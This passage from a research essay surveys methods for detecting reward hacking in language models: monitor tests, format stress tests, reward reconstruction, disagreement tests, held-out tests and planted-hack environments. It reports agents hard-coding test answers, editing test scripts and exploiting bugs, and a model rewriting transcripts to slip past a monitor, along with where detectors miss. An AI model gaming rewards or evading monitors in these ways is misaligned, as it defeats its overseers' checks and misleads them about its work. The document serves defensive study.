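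Anthropic has also measured how well its monitoring detects known hacks. In April 2026, it reported that the monitoring used for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, caught about 90% of the tested reward hacks often enough to rate them as severe. The hacks it did not reliably detect included stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grading model accepted it, and doing only the part of a task that would be graded. Both kinds of response may look ordinary, so an outlier score could easily miss them too.

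The monitoring was less reliable against deliberate evasion. When Mythos Preview could rewrite transcripts over several rounds and read the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the tested hacks fell below the threshold for a severe problem. Anthropic says it does not train directly against its monitors, though it uses their findings to fix training problems.

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method would provide nearly ideal data for a two-sample test. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an existing model, removes the model's last response and has a new model write a replacement, so both models respond to the same real prompts. OpenAI then searches the new responses for unfamiliar problems and estimates how often known ones will occur. After the release, it can check these estimates against real conversations.

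*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* finds that simulating deployment does much better than other approaches for behaviors whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. According to algeriatech.news, the method used 1.3 million conversations and correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard benchmarks. It also found a misbehavior in GPT-5.1 that traditional tests had missed.

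OpenAI could apply a classifier two-sample test to the old and new responses without collecting more data. The test would almost certainly reject the null hypothesis for a new model, but reviewers could examine the responses with the highest density ratios for behavior that nobody had identified.

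## Experiments that add a second measurement to separate harmful from harmless shifts

A two-sample test can show that outcomes changed, but not whether they got worse. People who monitor ordinary prediction models have the same problem. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that statistical tests on a model's inputs or outputs do not measure its performance, so they can raise an alarm when accuracy has not fallen.

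One remedy is to add a second measurement that is informative about value, used to test either whether the reward estimate is wrong about the new outcomes or whether those outcomes are good.

### Changing format and content separately

If a response scores well because of what it says, changing its layout should hardly affect the score. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, turn this idea into a test. The proxy reward is the score that a judge, such as GPT-4, gives to a response. The test works as follows:

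1. Make five versions of the response with a different layout but the same content, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs. Keep the length within 5%.
2. Make five versions with the same layout but different wording, by paraphrasing the response or extracting its key information.
3. Use two automated checks to discard versions whose meaning has drifted.
4. Score the remaining versions and calculate the average drop in score from changing the format (Δformat) and from changing the content (Δcontent).
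5. Flag the response if Δformat / (Δformat + Δcontent) is above 0.6.

In one example, the judge scored a repetitive response full of bullet points 8.2 out of 10, while people scored it 5.1. Changing its format lowered the score by 0.31, and changing its content raised it by 0.12. A clear summary got 8.1 from the judge and 7.9 from people. Its score fell by 0.08 when the format changed and by 0.15 when the content changed. This gives a ratio of 0.35, so the test does not flag it.

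The ratio ignores how large the drops are, so drops of 0.02 and 0.01 give a ratio of 0.67 and trigger a flag even though layout hardly affects the score. A small Δcontent also does not show that the content is poor, because paraphrases are supposed to keep the meaning, and a judge that scored only meaning would give them all about the same score.

Akter and colleagues also give a theorem that a high ratio implies a gap between the judge's score and the true reward of at least 1.5 × Δcontent, minus an allowance for changes in meaning. In the bullet-point example, Δcontent is negative, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a gap.

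### How well the stress test works

The main experiments trained Llama 3 models against fixed judges on four tasks, including summarization and answering questions with citations. Three people labeled 1,200 responses and found that about 17% exploited the judge.

The headline figures are a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6%, but these match the results for summarization with GPT-4 as the judge. In the tables, the figures over all the labeled responses are 71.7% and 75.2%. All these figures are for the stress test combined with two other detectors. One tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and people's, and the other looks for correct answers reached by invalid reasoning. Removing the stress test lowers the combined F-1 score from 0.734 to 0.694, so it helps, but much of the combined performance comes from the other two detectors.

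In the control most relevant to harmless shifts, the responses had really improved, and the false alarm rate was 3.2%. It is unclear how far those responses had moved from the starting model's, so this is not a comparison at equal distance, which the Wordle experiment attempted.

Akter and colleagues report that their method gives a warning a median of three checkpoints before people prefer the model's responses less than half the time. The warning comes from the correlation detector, not the stress test. With GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation between its scores and human ratings fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth, and the detector raised an alarm at the fourth. Tracking this correlation requires new human ratings throughout training. The published protocol also allows no alarms during the first five checkpoints, which are reserved for calibration, so a tester who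 followed it would have had less advance warning.

The paper reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for reinforcement learning outside language models. These figures come from the six detectors that Shihab and colleagues had already tested, two of which use the true reward, so they are not evidence for the stress test either.

However, that experiment includes a useful comparison with a detector based on distance from demonstrations. This detector trains a model to imitate experts and flags a run if the policy's KL divergence from the imitator exceeds 2.0. It flagged 71.2% of the hacked runs with a precision of 69.8%, which implies that it also flagged about 8% of the benign ones. Its F-1 score was 0.705, compared with 0.800 for the six detectors. The six detectors also flagged benign novelty. In a sample of 50 of their false alarms, 42% involved new but legitimate strategies. In one case,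 a simulated runner tried moving backward, which eventually led to a 12% gain in energy efficiency.

### What the stress test costs and misses

Scoring the ten altered versions in the stress test takes about 0.8 seconds per response and adds only 2.1% to training time. Calibration requires 100 labeled responses. Some human checking is also necessary, because the false alarm rate rises from 6.2% to 18.3% when a change of format fails the checks on meaning.

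The test is designed to detect exploits that depend on format, and it misses most others. Akter and colleagues built 150 examples of each of three exploits that still work when the format changes.

| Exploit | Stress test alone | Correlation detector alone | All three detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on format | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident false claims | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Agreeing with the user | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
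| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

A tester could design other perturbations, such as replacing each citation with a nonexistent one, and check whether the score falls. But the tester would have to suspect the exploit in advance.

### Reconstructing the reward behind the shift

*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the reward that an ideal classifier's log density ratio would recover, then breaks it into parts that people can inspect.

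For each prompt, they collect four responses from the SFT model and one from the trained model. A small network learns to pick out the trained model's response by giving it the highest score. This is much like a classifier two-sample test, except that the classifier always compares responses to the same prompt.

A sparse autoencoder then rewrites the network's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The reconstructed reward is a weighted sum of these features, so each one makes a definite contribution to a response's score. To find the features involved in hacking, Beigi and colleagues use a set of known hacked responses and calculate

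hacking index = (average contribution in hacked responses − average contribution in all responses) / standard deviation in all responses.

They flag a feature if its index is above 2 and it raises the reward of hacked responses. For example, suppose a feature for unnecessary caveats adds 0.5 to a hacked response's reward but only 0.2 to the average response's, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its index is 3, so the method flags it. A feature for answering the question might add 1.0 in both groups, and the method wouldn't flag it because its index is zero, even though it contributes more to the reward.

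To check the reconstruction, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on five known reward models. The reconstructed rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the originals, and their top 10% of responses overlapped by 89% to 93%. New policies trained on the reconstructed rewards were nearly as good as those trained on the originals, winning 46% to 49% of comparisons against them.

This accuracy alone does not help identify hacking, because a faithful copy of a flawed reward has the same flaws. The information about value comes from the labeled hacks. With those labels, the total contribution of the flagged features detected hacked responses with an AUROC of 0.91 in an experiment with a gold reward model, 0.88 for padded answers and 0.86 for needless refusals. The proxy reward alone reached at most 0.72. Response length reached 0.79 for padded answers, so a simple measurement does fairly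 well when the tester already knows what to look for.

The abstract also claims a precision above 90%. The results table gives an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.78 to 0.84, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Precision may exceed 90% at a strict threshold, but then the method would miss more hacks.

Beigi and colleagues obtained better evidence that the flagged features matter by retraining the models with a penalty on them. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. In the gold-model experiment, the gold reward rose from 3.52 to 4.38, compared with 3.78 for an ordinary KL penalty. Penalizing the flagged features therefore seems to have removed harmful changes while keeping useful ones.

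The method needs about 50,000 pairs of responses and 100 to 500 labeled hacks. Retraining a model takes another 20 to 50 GPU-hours on eight A100 processors. The method works only after training has finished, and it can miss a hack that nobody has labeled.

A reviewer could look for such hacks by reading the features that contribute most to the reconstructed reward. GPT-4o summarized the text that activates each flagged feature, and its descriptions, such as "restatement" and "refusal templates", are easy to judge. But real and invented citations might well activate the same features, and then nothing in the list would look suspicious.

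### Finding where the training data leave the answer open

A model's training data may determine the right answer for some new inputs but not others. In the trolley example, ordinary railway situations did not determine the answer to the hard case. If two models fit all the human labels but disagree about a new outcome, the labels do not determine its value. Models can disagree about outcomes that look familiar and agree about novel ones, so disagreement may be a better guide to risk than novelty.

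Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, base a test called Detectron on this idea. Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the right answer for each input stays the same. The shift is harmful if it may make a model's predictions less accurate. Detectron starts from a trained classifier and a small set of new, unlabeled inputs:

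1. Train another classifier of the same kind to fit the original labeled data but disagree with the first classifier on the new inputs.
2. Set aside the new inputs on which it disagrees, and train another classifier to disagree on the rest. Use up to five classifiers.
3. Record the share of new inputs on which at least one of them disagrees.
4. Repeat the procedure 100 times with held-out inputs from the original distribution. Raise an alarm if disagreement on the new inputs is higher than in 95% of these repetitions.

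Fitting the labeled data takes priority. With 50 new inputs, each disagreement has a weight of 1/51, so disagreeing on all 50 counts for less than getting one more labeled example right.

The table gives the share of trials in which each test detected a shift at a 5% false alarm rate. The Detectron figures are for a variant that measures how uncertain the classifiers' averaged predictions are.

| Shift | New inputs | Detectron | C2ST | MMD with a learned kernel | Mahalanobis-based score |
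|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 images | 50 | 92% | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 10 | 97% | 11% | 42% | 16% |
| Heart patients from another hospital | 10 | 45% | 15% | 9% | 11% |
| Heart patients from another hospital | 50 | 100% | 98% | 27% | 66% |

Detectron needs few inputs partly because the original classifier has already learned which features matter for the task. The classifiers also tend to disagree on inputs that the original one gets wrong. When Ginsberg and colleagues removed the inputs on which the classifiers disagreed, the original classifier's accuracy on the rest rose.

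However, accuracy fell under all of these shifts, so the table does not show whether Detectron ignores harmless ones. The 5% false alarm rate applies only when there is no shift. Detectron may also flag harmless shifts, because a flexible classifier can often learn to disagree using any unusual feature. For example, if every train in the training data is red and the new ones are blue, a classifier could reverse its answer for blue trains without getting any labeled example wrong. Disagreement would then detect novelty rather than harm, unless the original training taught the model to ignore color.

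In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) list Detectron among the methods with no guarantee against false alarms on harmless shifts. Their own method samples many plausible versions of a model's last layer and measures how much their predictions differ from the model's usual ones. It doesn't retrain anything, so it needs much less compute than Detectron. They prove that it resists false alarms on harmless shifts under certain assumptions, and report low false alarm rates in experiments.

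Other methods track errors directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether a model's average loss has risen too far above its level before deployment. The equivalent test for reward hacking would check whether the optimized policy's true reward has fallen below the reference policy's. When labels are unavailable, *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses estimated errors instead and calibrates the alarm threshold to allow for imperfect estimates. For an optimized policy, those estimates would have to be reliable on the kind of outcomes that the reward model may have scored wrongly.

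### Applying disagreement to reward models

Ginsberg and colleagues tested only classifiers, but they suggest that a version of the method for numerical predictions could train models to make the largest possible errors on new inputs. Reward models are simpler to apply the method to, because they usually learn from comparisons, and deciding which of two responses is better is a classification problem.

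A tester could pair each optimized response with the SFT model's response to the same prompt, then train new reward models to match the original human comparisons while scoring the SFT response higher in the new pairs. If the models can easily do both, the human comparisons do not establish that the optimized responses are better.

This would require the original comparisons, the reward model's training recipe and a held-out set of comparisons for calibration. A full calibration could take up to 500 short training runs. In one image experiment, training each classifier on ten batches was enough for nearly perfect detection, so each run might take little compute.

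The calibration pairs also need to be similar in difficulty to the pairs being tested. Two SFT responses are often close in quality, and a new reward model can easily reverse a close comparison. The optimized response usually scores much higher than the SFT response, so that preference could be harder to reverse even if the score is wrong. Calibrating on close pairs could therefore hide a hack. The test could also flag a harmless shift if every optimized response contains the same harmless phrase, because a new reward model can reverse all the pairs by penalizing that phrase.

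Akter and colleagues tried a simpler version that measures disagreement among several reward models without training them to disagree. Its F1 score on their labeled responses was 0.687, below the 0.734 of their three detectors combined.

Any such test will miss errors in the human labels. If raters consistently prefer flattering answers, every reward model that fits their choices will score those answers higher, and there will be no disagreement to detect. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that the test can also fail if the original type of model is too limited for the task.

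### Held-out tests and language-model judges

Researchers can sometimes check outcomes without using the proxy reward. In *EvilGenie*, for example, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 difficult programming problems, along with test files that the agents could read and edit. They held out 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten. A solution that passes the visible tests but fails a held-out one may have hard-coded the visible answers.

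Three commercial agents (Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI) each attempted every problem. Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out test. Human reviewers found that seven were hacks and three were heuristics, meaning shortcuts that solve only some cases. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case.

The tables also show seven hacks that this rule missed. Three failed the visible tests, so they earned no proxy reward, and four passed all the tests. One of the four was a correct program by an agent that had also edited the test script. The misses are therefore less serious than the 50% detection rate suggests. But three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions to well-specified problems also passed all the tests without solving the problems in general, because the tests did not cover enough cases.

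Held-out tests are easy to run if a good set already exists, and Gabor and colleagues suggest using them to decide which solutions a language model should examine. They found that a GPT-5 judge, which read each problem and the submitted code, was more accurate than the tests. It flagged 1% of the benign solutions and missed two of the 12 cases that people had confirmed. Both misses were on ambiguous problems, where the tests reject some valid answers or contradict the problem statement. Nobody reviewed most of the unflagged solutions, so there may be other misses.

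Harder tasks produce more false alarms. The evaluation organization METR found that GPT-5 hacked in 18 of 789 runs on longer tasks. It also found that a GPT-5 judge missed the same 16.7% of hacks but flagged 4.6% of benign runs. Because only 2.3% of runs contained hacks, about 30% of the runs the judge flagged would be actual hacks.

### Planted hacks

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* avoids the need for a judge by planting opportunities to hack. It places text games inside a simulated file system. Some files contain a puzzle's solution or source code with an exploitable bug. In two-player games, others reveal the opponent's instructions or let the agent change them. The software records exactly when an agent uses one of these opportunities.

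Across 12 models, the average hack rate was 17.2%. It was 34.8% for exploiting bugs but only 3.8% for changing the opponent's instructions. A model's rate on one kind of hack is a poor predictor of its rate on another. For example, GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution but exploited a bug in 28% of its attempts.

The check is almost always right about whether an agent took a planted action, but taking that action isn't always reward hacking. An agent may open a file while exploring, and a weak model may trigger a bug by accident. The method also covers only planted hacks, and it is hard to use with large, messy software projects because each bug has to suit its game and the original environment must have few bugs.

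These environments are probably more useful for evaluating a detector than for replacing one. For example, they could supply some of the additional loopholes needed for a matched comparison of hacked and benign policies.

### How much a second signal helps

Suppose 10% of 1,000 training runs produce a hack, and a shift test flags 90% of the hacks and 60% of the benign runs. The test raises 630 alarms (90 + 540), of which only 14% are real. Now suppose a second signal flags 80% of the hacks and 10% of the benign runs, and the tester raises an alarm only when both signals flag a run.

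| Rule | Hacks flagged, of 100 | Benign runs flagged, of 900 | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift test alone | 90 | 540 | 14% |
| Second signal alone | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Both, if independent | 72 | 54 | 57% |
| Both, if every run with the second signal also triggers the shift test | 80 | 90 | 47% |

Most of the improvement comes from the second signal. The original odds of a hack are 1 to 9. An alarm from the shift test multiplies these odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and the second signal multiplies them by 0.8/0.1 = 8. If the signals are independent, the final odds are 12 to 9, or 57%. If hacked and benign runs were equally likely to trigger the shift test, its factor would be 1 and it would add no evidence.

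Independence here means that among hacked runs, and separately among benign ones, the shift test's result doesn't help predict the second signal's. This is doubtful, because a benign run that changes the layout of every response will probably trigger the shift test and is also more likely than other benign runs to fail a format stress test. A hack that looks like an ordinary answer may pass both tests. Using disagreement between models as the second signal has the same problem when the disagreement depends on unusual features.

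In the last row of the table, the shift test adds no evidence once the second signal is known. A combination can do slightly worse. If the benign flags overlap completely but the two signals miss different hacks, requiring both signals catches only 70 hacks, and 44% of alarms are real.

The shift test can still save work as a first screen. In this example, the tester applies the second measurement to 630 runs instead of 1,000. If people have to review the outcomes at $50 per run, screening saves $18,500. If the signals are independent, it also misses eight hacks that the second measurement would have caught. Screening may not be worthwhile when a missed hack has serious consequences. If the second measurement is a set of automated tests that costs a few cents, it makes more sense to apply it to every run.

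A more selective screen would help much more. If the shift test flagged only 20% of benign runs, perhaps after calibration on other benign policies, 270 runs would need the second measurement. If the two signals were independent, 80% of the final alarms would be real.

The tester should also apply the second measurement to a random sample of the runs that the shift test did not flag. This estimates how many hacks the screen misses and tests the independence assumption. In the original example, ten of the 370 unflagged runs are hacks, so a sample of 100 would contain about three. That is too few for a precise estimate from one batch, but the tester can pool results over many batches.
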